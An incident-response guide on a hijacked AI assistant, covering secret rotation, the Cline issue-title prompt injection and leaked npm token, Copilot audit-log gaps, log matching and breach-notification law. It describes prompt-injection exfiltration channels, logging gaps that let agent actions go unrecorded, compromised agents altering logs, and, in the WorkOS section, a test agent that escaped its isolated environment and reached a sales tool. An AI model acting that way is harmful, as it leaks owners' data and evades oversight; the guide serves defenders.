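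Search tools miss some secrets and can't test others. GitGuardian found that 46% of critical secrets can't be checked automatically to see whether they still work, often because they are ordinary passwords or belong to lesser-known services. A team that replaces only the secrets it can confirm as working would leave these in place. Someone has to ask the owner of each remaining secret what it gives access to.

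### Access created during the incident

An attacker who gets in may quickly create a second way back. In May 2026, an intruder guessed a weak password and broke into a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers monitor. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that within 22 seconds the intruder had deleted the existing sign-in keys, added a new one and changed the administrator's password. Attackers do something similar in Amazon's cloud, where they create new access keys for the user accounts behind keys for Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes ways to detect this. Replacing only the original Bedrock key would leave the attacker's new key working.

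Access of this kind has no legitimate user, so the team can remove it without replacing it. It includes new keys, newly approved applications, mail-forwarding rules, added users and shared folders. The team should record and remove each one before issuing any new secrets. Otherwise, a forwarding rule could send the attacker an email containing a new password.

A colleague may have created some of these secrets for ordinary reasons. The team should ask that person by phone or face to face, because an attacker with access to the mailbox could answer an email. If the hijacked agent created a key as part of its normal work, the key's value probably passed through the model, so the team should replace it even if the employee asked for it.

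### The token that Cline failed to revoke

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) posted on its GitHub page. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could use an issue's title to hijack this agent and make it run commands.

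The only valuable secret directly exposed to the agent was an API key for its language model. But the job that ran the agent shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A hijacked agent could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the normal versions of Cline. A responder who listed only the secrets in the agent's environment would have missed the publishing tokens, which were the most dangerous secrets.

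Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. On 10 February, Cline told Khan that it had rotated the credentials. The same day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have publishing credentials that still worked, and forwarded the warning to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had now completed a full rotation and that none of the old tokens was valid.

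One exposed token still worked because someone had deleted the wrong one during the first round of replacements. It was a token for npm, which distributes Cline's command-line tool. Cline had checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline had also compared past releases with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. The comparison was useful evidence about what had happened up to 9 February, but it could not show whether the old token still worked.

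At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the bad one, marked the bad one as withdrawn and revoked the right token. By then the bad version had been downloaded about 4,000 times. The title of Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* equates these downloads with 4,000 machines, but one machine can download a package many times.

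The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, and changed nothing else. GitLab's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes OpenClaw as non-malicious. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible or confirmed how they got the token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that they "reportedly" exploited the issue-sorting agent. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, so someone may have stolen the token before the flaw became public.

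Cline could have caught the mistake by using the exposed token to send npm a harmless request, such as asking which account the token belonged to. A successful reply would have shown that the token still worked. This test requires the old secret, which a team may overwrite when it saves the new one, so the team should keep the old secret somewhere secure until the service has rejected it.

Other services also have management pages that give an incomplete picture. When an organisation's administrator revokes a member's token on Hugging Face, the token loses access to that organisation but "continues to work elsewhere". GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* describes a page that lists only one type of token, and only those that can access the organisation. An empty list on such a page doesn't prove that a particular token has stopped working.

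Cline afterwards began requiring staff to verify rotations and switched to a system in which each publishing job authenticates to npm without a stored token. That system would have prevented the attack only if npm also rejected the old kind of token, although Grith argues that the system alone would have been enough. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* reports that the attacker's long-lived token bypassed a trusted publishing process that Cline's developers had already set up.

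Cline's users then had to decide which of their own secrets to replace. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) told anyone who installed the bad version to rotate every credential accessible on that machine. Endor Labs considered the overall impact low. OpenClaw can run commands and read files, so Snyk's advice makes sense for a machine where OpenClaw ran. A user who can show that it never started can reasonably keep those credentials.

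### How quickly thieves try keys and how long keys last

Once a key is public, someone may try it within minutes. In May 2026, researchers put working AWS keys on a decoy AI server and recorded when anyone used them. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that in six cases the key was first used 30 to 105 seconds after someone read it. A seventh case took 37 minutes. AWS typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after a request, so in the six fast cases a team watching those logs would have learned of the theft only after the first use.

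Removing the exposed copy did not stop the thieves, who were still trying the keys at least 17 hours after the researchers had shut down the server. Codatus, which is developing software to monitor GitHub settings, found the same pattern when it put AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for between one minute and 12 hours. According to *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), outsiders first used a key after six minutes, and 38 of the 139 recorded uses came after the repository was private again.

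Both experiments covered only AWS keys in places that automated scanners search constantly. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites an earlier test in which someone used a key within 127 seconds of its being leaked on GitHub. A key that a hijacked agent sends to one attacker may spread less widely, but that attacker was looking for keys and may use it just as quickly.

Some providers disable leaked keys themselves. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) notes that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public leaks by disabling keys or notifying their owners, but it also found 1,748 working keys for 14 services on live websites. In the Codatus experiment, AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to remove the most dangerous permissions from each key. Providers are unlikely to notice a key that leaked privately.

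Many owners never replace a leaked key. Of the secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2022 and confirmed as working, 64% still worked when it tested them again in January 2026. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web summary of the same research, gives 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. These figures come from a company that sells a remedy for leaked secrets, and they include hobby projects whose owners may have ignored the warning or never seen it. They don't show how often a company leaves a key in place after a known incident, but they do show that a leaked key is unlikely to expire by itself before a thief tries to use it.

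### Replacing a key without breaking what uses it

GitGuardian attributes much of this neglect to fear of outages. A key may be in build systems, several repositories and software images, and outside suppliers may have copies too. Many teams can't tell what will stop working if they disable it, so they do nothing. If the service allows two keys at once, a team can avoid most outages by working in this order:

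1. **Issue** a new key while the old one still works, with only the permissions the job needs.
2. **Deploy** it to every program that uses the old key. The service's log may show which programs have not switched yet.
3. **Disable** the old key at the service that issued it.
4. **Test** both keys directly against the service. It should reject the old key and accept the new one.
5. **Watch** for further attempts to use the old key, and for programs that have stopped working.

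Testing the new key before disabling the old one can also prevent an outage. In one experiment by Kenney and colleagues, the vault held a valid key, but the connector sent it in the wrong part of the request. The key stayed secret, but the service refused the call. A team that had already disabled the old key would have lost access to the service.

Failed attempts to use the old key can reveal an attacker. On 9 August, Cloudflare received a request to check whether a customer's API token worked. The token was invalid, so the request returned an error. Cloudflare later traced the request to the attacker who went on to enter its Salesforce system. A team can also leave a fake key in the file where the real one used to be. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an intrusion that the company contained within minutes because the attacker tested a planted AWS key and set off an alert.

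The drawback is that the old key keeps working during the first two steps, which can take hours or days. That is acceptable when the agent could have read the key but there is no sign that it did. If the attacker probably has the key, the team should disable it first and accept the outage. The team should then repair the affected programs by giving them the new key, because reactivating the old one would also let the attacker back in.

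### The secrets in the invented example

Suppose the software that runs the assistant keeps one API key in an environment variable and uses it to call the language model. None of the assistant's tools can run code or read files on the machine that holds the key, so the team could leave the key alone. But if replacing it takes five minutes and affects nothing else, the team may as well do it.

The team can keep the database connection's static secret if the broker's log matches the services' logs and the broker's operator has found no break-in. The other three connections use OAuth, so they get new tokens if the employee reconnects them.

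How soon the team needs to replace the three forgotten keys depends on the drive's log. If the log shows that the assistant never opened the files containing them and never saw a key in search results, the team can replace the keys over the next week using the five steps. It should still replace them, because everyone with access to those files can read the keys, and so could the next hijacked assistant.

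Suppose instead that the log shows the assistant opened the file with the cloud storage key at 10:05. Disabling the key immediately would stop the company's online shop for two hours and cost $10,000. Switching the shop to a new key first would avoid the outage but give a thief two more hours to do $200,000 of damage. Disabling the key first is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the damage is more than 5%. The chance is probably higher than that if the assistant opened the file while following an attacker's instructions.

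The team should disable the storage key before changing the payroll password, because the script containing that password is in the storage. If the team changed the password first and saved the new one in the same script, a thief with the storage key could read it.

The mailbox takes the most work because the team has no record of what the assistant read there and has to search all 40,000 messages for secrets. Suppose the team finds 26 possible keys and passwords, of which nine still work, twelve have expired and five can't be tested automatically. It would replace the nine, starting with any that give access to customer data, and ask the owners of the five untested ones what they are for.

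Finally, suppose the team finds a forwarding rule, added at 10:40, that the employee doesn't recognise. The assistant's tools can't create forwarding rules, so someone must have used a copied token or signed in to the account. The team should delete the rule, replace all four of the broker's credentials and treat the employee's account as compromised too.

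## Whether data left, and how to tell

Replacing a secret stops an attacker from using it but doesn't bring back anything the attacker has already copied. The security team in the invented example still has to find out whether data left between 09:00 and 11:20. The evidence is split between the company that supplies the assistant and each connected service, and the employer's own network may have none.

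### What each record can prove

The software around the model usually keeps a trace of each session. A full trace contains the user's prompts, the text the agent retrieved, every tool call with its arguments, and the replies. Only this record can connect a planted instruction with what the agent did next. It is more reliable than the agent's account, because ordinary software records the tool calls even when an attacker has fooled the model. But the trace may show only what the agent tried to do, and it won't include anything a thief does with a copied token from another machine.

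The provider's administrative logs show who connected each service, who changed the agent's settings and who signed in. They could prove, for example, that the mailbox connector was active at 09:00 or that someone added another connector at 09:30, but they don't normally list the messages the agent read.

A connected service's access log lists the requests that reached the service, including any made with stolen credentials. If the service logs reads as well as changes, the log is the best evidence of which files were opened. It doesn't show what happened to a file afterwards, so the entry is the same whether an assistant read a contract to summarise it or to leak it.

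Network records from the employer's firewall or web proxy (a server that passes on the company's web traffic) show when a device connected to an outside site and how much data it sent. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, they show the site's name but not the full web address, which is where an image request carries stolen text.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, search queries and identity behind each interaction. Because these logs contain personal and confidential data, it also recommends restricting access to them, limiting how long the company keeps them and masking what it can. If the law bars a company from keeping a log, the company can't use that log in an investigation.

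### Matching the records

The team has to put events from several logs into one sequence, and their clocks may differ. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent clocks and delays among the difficulties of reporting agent incidents. To correct for a clock difference, the team can look for an event that appears in two logs. If the assistant's trace shows it opening the outsider's document at 09:00:04 and the drive's log shows the same event at 08:59:51, the team can add 13 seconds to every time in the drive's log. It should also check time zones, since many services log in UTC.

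Next, the team picks out the assistant's requests by its token or application identifier. In Microsoft 365, a file that a user opens directly appears as a "FileAccessed" event, while a file that Copilot reads for the user appears in a "CopilotInteraction" record. Pistachio, a security training company, considers this the right design in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, because the user never opened the file. The record also includes identifiers for the conversation and its messages, so a responder can find which exchange led to each read.

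The last step is to match individual objects, such as files or messages, between the assistant's trace and the service's log, using the identifiers the service gives them. If the drive received a request that isn't in the trace, either the trace is incomplete or someone else has the token. If the trace has a call that the drive never logged, the call may have failed, or the drive may not log reads.

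An agent that passes work to other agents needs an additional identifier. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, in which every search, tool call and handover belonging to one task carries the same identifier. This works well within a company's own systems, but an outside mail service probably won't record the identifier, so the team would still have to match requests to that service by time and object.

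This shows what the assistant did, but not whether the employee or the attacker wanted it. The team can start with each prompt the employee typed and mark the tool calls the task needed. For each remaining call, the team can check what the assistant read just before it, then ask the employee about any that are still unclear. An attacker may want a file that the employee's task also required, so the team should count a call as the attacker's if it could have served either of them.

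Rerunning the session is a poor way to determine whether data left. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct events from logs. They also warn that a model helping with the analysis may refuse to process hostile text. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the worse possibility that an attacker exploits the agent doing the analysis and makes it disclose information too.

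An AI browser's log may record only that the agent clicked at a certain position on a page. Investigators then have to work out what the click did, such as approving a payment or sharing a folder, which is harder if the page has changed since.

### How data gets out and what it leaves behind

Each outward channel leaves its main trace in a different place.

| Channel | Where to look | Why the team might find nothing |
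|---|---|---|
| **Link or image that the user's browser fetches** | The assistant's saved reply and the employer's proxy log | The user was off the company network, or the address belonged to a trusted site |
| **Request from the provider's servers** | The provider's record of the addresses the agent opened | The provider keeps no such record, or won't share it |
| **Message or file share through a legitimate tool** | Sent mail, the mail service's log and the file store's sharing log | The agent deleted the message, or the log had expired |
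| **Data passed to a poisoned tool** | The arguments of the tool call, and connections from the machine where the tool ran | The tool took data that the model never handled |

EchoLeak and AgentFlayer both used images to send data out. Browser history may not help, because it normally lists the pages a person visited and not each image on them. The saved reply is a better place to look, if the product keeps its original text. This channel is still relevant, as OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through crafted web addresses.

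An employer's network monitoring can't detect a hosted assistant leaking mail from its provider's servers, as ShadowLeak showed. The messages go straight from the mail service to those servers, so the employer's network carries only the encrypted traffic between the employee's browser and the assistant. That traffic looks the same whether the assistant is summarising mail or leaking it.

Using a legitimate tool leaves much better evidence, because the connected service records the message or share under the employee's name. But if a hijacked assistant shares a folder with an outside account, the data leaves only when someone opens or copies it. The file store may log those later reads under the outsider's name or, if the link needs no sign-in, under no name. A responder who searches only for the employee's activity would find the share but miss the reads.

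The team should assume that the operator of a poisoned tool kept everything the agent passed to it. The trace can show what the agent passed, but not what else a tool on the user's machine took from files or environment variables, so the team also needs that machine's own records. With postmark-mcp, the evidence was in the mail log instead.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit log

A service may fail to log actions that its provider says it logs. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, a researcher at Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*). He found that anyone could get a summary of a file, with no record of the file in the log, by asking Copilot not to link to it.

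Korman found the problem by chance while testing software that relied on the audit log. Ordinary users could therefore have caused gaps in the log without meaning to, although nobody has published a count. Michael Bargury of Zenity had described the same flaw about a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August 2025. On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers. It did not list the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, because customers didn't have to install anything. The fix couldn't restore log entries that Copilot had never written, so a company investigating an incident from before 18 August 2025 still can't treat a missing log entry as proof that Copilot didn't access a file.

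While the audit log gap was open, a customer could not have used its own log to rule out an attack through EchoLeak, which Microsoft patched in May 2025. An instruction like the one that hid the malicious email from Copilot's cited sources might also have kept a stolen file out of the log, though Aim Labs did not report testing that.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found another logging gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of administrative change. A person with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the changed version without leaving the expected entries. Outsiders could then have questioned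 the agent anonymously. Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for signed-in users, so those conversations would not have been logged either.

Microsoft had fixed all four by early October 2025, but by November Datadog found that two of them, the changes to sign-in and to conversation recording, had again stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog said it continued. For the affected period, Datadog suggests searching the sign-in and Microsoft Graph activity logs for Copilot Studio's application identifier. That would show who had used the product, and the team could then ask them what they had changed.

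Both discoveries came from performing a known action and checking whether the log recorded it. A deployer can run the same test on each connector before an incident, using a harmless file and a test account. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that an entry was missing, because entries can arrive late. A team that finds nothing in the log an hour after an incident should search again the next day.

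### What Copilot and ChatGPT record now

If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft logs activity in its own Copilot products without further setup or charge. Each record lists the user, the time, the application and the resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, it can also show the type of access, such as reading or changing, and whether the attempt succeeded. Another field shows whether Microsoft detected an injection attempt in that resource. A detection is a good lead, but the absence of one is weaker evidence because EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier.

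The audit log doesn't contain the text of prompts or replies. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes this as a privacy and security choice, because an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise read everyone's conversations in the log. The text can appear separately in Microsoft's activity explorer. Bertram (2026) explains in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* that investigators may find the user, time, application and files there but no prompt, either because Microsoft's system never captured the text or because their account lacks permission to read it. They need to know which, since an administrator can grant a missing permission but can't recover text that no system saved.

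Microsoft can also audit AI applications from other companies, but only if the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go billing. It keeps those records for 180 days.

OpenAI has added much of its connector logging recently. In December 2025, it launched a platform that lets companies export logs within minutes as files that can't be altered. The launch added records of administrative changes, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI now also logs requests to connected applications. According to Elastic, whose software can collect these logs, they include the connector, the user, the conversation, the text of the request and any items returned. Separate records show when someone connected or disconnected an application. OpenAI also logs runs, connector calls and memory access for agents that a company has built inside ChatGPT.

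These fields would answer many of a responder's questions about a hijacked assistant. However, OpenAI provides them only to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, so a company on the cheaper Business plan doesn't have them. Coverage also varies by application, and OpenAI tells customers to confirm it for each one before relying on the logs. Elastic notes that OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, so a company that discovers a hijack six weeks later will have them only if it exported copies in time.

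Getting access to logs can also take time. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages, although an administrator can grant access to some other logs. If the owner is away when an incident occurs, the team may have to start investigating without those messages.

A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's API usually has to record the agent's tool calls in its own software. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes an audit log for these customers, but someone has to enable it first, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee how long it will keep the entries. Customers of Claude or any other assistant should ask the vendor before an incident whether the logs cover each connector's requests and results, which plans include them, and how long the vendor keeps them.

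### The records that experts want

In a paper published in September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues combined advice from 23 experts in universities and industry into a list of 17 items that a report on a compromised agent should contain. The items about the session include every message between agent and user, the model's reasoning, the source of any outside data, and everything the agent read or wrote. Those about the agent's abilities include each tool call with its arguments and response, the identity the agent used, the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, and the tokens involved. The rest concern communication between agents.

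In the list, the team would record which tools the assistant had available and which it used, along with how independently it was designed to act and how independently it could act at the time. For example, an assistant might be designed to ask before sending mail, but the employee might have turned that confirmation off.

Such records would make the matching far easier, particularly the full text the agent was given. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store this text securely because a planted instruction may exist only while the agent is running. If an attacker removes the hidden text from the shared document at 09:30, the trace could be the only remaining copy of it.

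The experts' list mostly covers the agent's side of events, so a team would still need the connected service's log to detect the use of a copied token. Storing usable tokens in a log would give attackers another place to steal them, but a hash, like the one GitHub keeps, identifies the token without that risk. The paper leaves open which items should be compulsory, and no one has tested how well the list works in a real investigation.

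The records may also be false. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could change its logs, and that an attacker who knows what a company records could design an attack to avoid being recorded. The thief in the Drift case deleted query jobs from Salesforce, though the logs survived. To prevent tampering, the software should send log entries to a store where the agent has no permission to change or delete them.

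The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act doesn't require specific fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to tell which files an agent had read.

Six months can also be too short. An attacker might plant a rule in an agent's memory in January that has no effect until August. By then, the company could have deleted the record of how the rule got there. The requirement doesn't apply yet, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An assistant that summarises mail and files probably won't count as high-risk even then.

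### What the team can conclude

For each set of data, the team in the invented example can reach one of three findings: data left, adequate logs show no sign that it left, or the team can't tell whether it left. Suppose the assistant can also open web pages from its vendor's servers, and the matched records show the following.

| Time | What the assistant did | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
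| **09:00** | Opened the outsider's document | The drive's log and the trace agree |
| **09:06 to 09:13** | Searched the mailbox four times | The trace has the search terms but not the results, and the mail service doesn't log reads |
| **09:14** | Opened a page on an unfamiliar site | The vendor's log has the site's name but not the full address |
| **10:02** | Emailed two price lists to an outside address | The mail service has the whole message |
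| **10:30 to 10:40** | Looked up 12 customers | The database's log lists all 12 |

Suppose also that the drive's log lists the 45 files the assistant opened that morning and shows no new shares. The assistant's saved replies contain no outside links or images, the logs show no other outbound requests, and every request came from the assistant's usual address. The employee doesn't recognise the email sent at 10:02.

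The two price lists left at 10:02, so the incident involved a loss of data. The team has to save the message and the logs, tell whoever is responsible for the price lists, and find out who the loss affects. It should also replace any secrets in the attachments. A promise from the recipient to delete the attachments wouldn't prove that no copy remains. Legal notification deadlines may already be running.

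**No sign in adequate logs.** The assistant looked up the 12 customers after its last outward request, so their details couldn't have left in the email or the web request. It opened 40 of the files after 09:14, and the only later outward message contained nothing but the price lists. The team can reasonably treat the customer details and these 40 files as not having left.

An organization that finds no evidence that data left should record which logs support that finding and what period they cover, then check for late entries the next day. It should still tell the people responsible for the data that a hijacked assistant read it, since some duties may arise from the access alone. The session must also stay closed, because its conversation history still contains the customers' details and the assistant could send them out if someone resumed the session.

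The team cannot determine whether data left. The web request at 09:14 may have carried data in its address. Anything the assistant had read by then could have left, including two company files and an unknown number of messages. The team can narrow this down by running the same four searches without the assistant and excluding messages that arrived later. If 310 messages match, for example, the uncertainty covers those messages and the two files instead of the whole mailbox.

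The team should immediately ask the vendor for the full address, before the vendor deletes it. A 600-character address could have carried roughly 100 words, which is plenty for a password but far too little for 310 messages. If the team can't get the address, it has to replace any secrets in the messages and files, and tell the people responsible for the data that it may have left. The team should also arrange for the vendor to record full addresses in future.

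In that situation, the company's announcing that it had found "no evidence of exfiltration" would be accurate but misleading. A clean log is strong evidence only if the log was likely to record a theft. Suppose the team thinks, before checking, that there is a 50% chance that data left. If its logs would reveal 95% of such thefts, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would reveal only 10%, finding nothing lowers it only to about 47%.

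## Who has to be told, and what to tell them

The security team in the invented example knows that two price lists leaked and that the details of 12 customers probably did not. It does not know what the web request at 09:14 contained. Four groups outside the team each need a different part of this information.

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners of connected services** | Search their own logs, end tokens and check other customers | The application, the token, the times and the operations |
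| **The agent's vendor** | Fix a flaw, look for the same attack elsewhere and supply missing records | The conversation, the tool calls and the planted document |
| **People whose data was exposed** | Watch for fraud and change passwords | Which data, in plain words, and what to do about it |
| **Regulators** | Check what the company did and ask for more | How many people, what kinds of data, the likely consequences and the measures taken |

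A service owner may be an outside company, such as the mail provider, or a colleague, such as the person responsible for the customer database.

### Why service owners need notice

The mail service received valid tokens all morning, so it probably doesn't know anything happened. Once it does, it can help in ways the employer can't. It may keep server records that customers never see, and it can reject a token on its own systems without waiting for the assistant's vendor. It can also search all its customers' accounts for the same application, or for mail to the same outside address.

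In the Drift thefts, Google revoked the Drift Email tokens. The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* reports that Google also notified the administrators of the affected Workspace accounts, who could then search their own systems. Even an organisation that lost nothing may have useful evidence. Okta, for example, found failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce system.

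Revoking stolen tokens without telling customers leaves them unable to deal with what the thief already has. Cloudflare was in this position for three days before it heard about the Drift theft. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application, which let companies it had no way to contact check their own systems for it.

A large provider may do little with a report about one mailbox. The report is more likely to get attention if the application involved serves many customers, because the provider then has its own reason to investigate.

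### What a useful notice contains

The notice to a service owner should include the application's identifier, which lets the owner pick out the agent's requests, and a hash of the token, which narrows the search to one connection. It should not include the token itself, because the notice will end up in a support ticket that many people may be able to read. Times need a time zone and a warning if the attack may have started earlier. The notice should also list the operations seen, the data involved, what the team has revoked, what the team still doesn't know, and a person to call.

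The team should send the notice from an account that the hijacked agent could not read. It should keep the planted instructions out of the message, since the recipient may have an AI assistant that reads incoming mail. If the recipient needs the document that contains those instructions, the team can send it separately in a password-protected file.

Another reason to disclose sparingly is that, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn, someone could attack an organisation just to make it reveal confidential information in the incident report. They distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should disclose. A full transcript of the assistant's session belongs with the evidence to keep.

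In the invented example, the team could send this to the mail service's security staff:

> **Subject:** Hijacked AI assistant used one of our mailboxes. Please keep your logs
>
> On 2 March, an AI assistant connected to an employee's mailbox followed instructions that an outsider had hidden in a document.
>
> **Application and tokens:** [application ID]; [hashes of the access tokens]
>
> **Time window:** 09:00 to 11:20 UTC. The attack may have begun earlier.
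>
> **Operations seen:** Four searches between 09:06 and 09:13. One message sent at 10:02 to [outside address] with two attachments.
>
> **Data concerned:** The two attachments left. Text from up to 310 other messages may have left.
>
> **Revoked:** The application's grant for this mailbox, at 11:30 UTC.
>
> **Still unknown:** Which messages the assistant read, and whether anyone else has a copy of a token.
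>
> **Requests:** Please keep all records for these tokens from 1 March. Can you tell us which messages they were used to read, and from which network addresses? Has this application sent mail to the same outside address from other customers' accounts?
>
> **Contact:** [name, telephone number and case number]

The notice to the company that runs the drive would also include the ID of the outsider's document, so the company can find out who else received it. The assistant's vendor would get the conversation ID and a request for the full web address opened at 09:14. The colleague responsible for the customer database would get the names of the 12 customers.

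### OpenCode and WorkOS

Two companies' disclosures in autumn 2026 show how much a company may be able to say in the first few days, though neither case involved a hijacking of the company's own agent.

OpenCode makes an AI coding agent and runs an optional hosted service called Console, where teams can store their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. On the night of 16 October, an intruder got into one of its older systems. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the next morning OpenCode emailed the 1.4% of Console users it considered affected, under the subject line "Action Required: Potential provider key breach."

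The email rightly told users to revoke their keys with each provider, since deleting a key from Console does not revoke it. OpenCode also said publicly that anyone who had not received the email was unaffected. This spared most users any work, provided OpenCode had identified the right 1.4%. A company can misjudge who is affected, as Salesloft did in its first statements about Drift.

OpenCode did not say when the intruder first got in, so users could not tell how far back to check their bills. It said only that keys "may have been exposed", and did not confirm that anyone had copied or used one. Some users reported charges for usage that wasn't theirs, including one who reported $449 across two providers and another who reported $1,700. Nobody has confirmed that these charges came from the breach, but a user who waited for OpenCode to confirm a theft would have risked similar charges.

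WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access software to other companies, found on 30 October that someone had been taking records from an internal sales tool. It published its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November. In it, WorkOS listed the kinds of data involved, including contact details and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions, and warned customers about phishing messages that might refer to real conversations. WorkOS also said the investigation was continuing and that it would contact affected customers directly.

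Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) added important details missing from the first bulletin. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, five days before the only date in that bulletin. Some support messages had included the email addresses of customers' own users. On 30 and 31 October, WorkOS had also revoked or rotated credentials for the services connected to the tool.

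The update also gave a different account of the cause. The first bulletin had described the use of an AI-assisted hacking tool and discussed the growing use of such tools in real intrusions. The update explained that a security researcher had been testing an AI agent, which escaped its isolated environment and got into the sales tool with a weak, predictable credential. The researcher came forward after reading the first bulletin. A forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which supports the explanation well. The only evidence that the researcher deleted the data and never shared it is the researcher's own statement.

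Publishing early was still the better choice because the first bulletin led WorkOS to the source. The bulletin would have been more useful with a provisional start date and a plain statement that WorkOS did not yet know who was responsible.

### Legal duties

Most breach laws deal with notifying regulators, investors and the people whose data was exposed. When a deployer asks its mail provider for help, often no law requires either of them to act.

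| Rule | Trigger | Who gets the notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 33** | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | Where feasible, 72 hours after becoming aware |
| **GDPR, Article 34** | A personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| **NIS2, Article 23** | A significant incident at a company the directive covers | A national authority or response team, and sometimes customers | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that |
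| **US state breach laws** | Unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of personal data, or in some states access to them | Residents, and often the state's attorney general | Varies; 30 days for residents in California and New York |
| **SEC rule of 2023** | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that decision |
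| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | A serious incident, defined by harm, involving a high-risk AI system | The market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases |

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, puts the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the invented example, the employer is the controller, and the assistant's vendor is probably a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf.

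According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*, a processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. This applies even when the risk is low, so the vendor shouldn't decide for its customers that a breach is too minor to mention. The controller's report to the authority must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response. If the controller doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send them in phases. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

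The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022) treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The employee's suspicion at 11:20 might not meet that standard. Suppose the team matches its logs and, at 14:00 that Monday, concludes that the assistant read personal messages for an attacker. The employer then has until 14:00 on Thursday.

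The employer should probably report the breach, because text from the 310 messages may have left its systems and some of it could harm people. The 12 customers' details probably did not leave, so the employer might reasonably record that part of the incident without notifying those customers under Article 34. If one of the 310 messages contained an employee's medical certificate, that employee would have a much stronger claim to a direct warning.

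These rules may change. The part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules is already in force, but the part on data protection is still a proposal. EU governments agreed their position on the proposal in the Council on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. They would use a national entry point that also accepted NIS2 reports. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission had wanted a single entry point for the whole EU.

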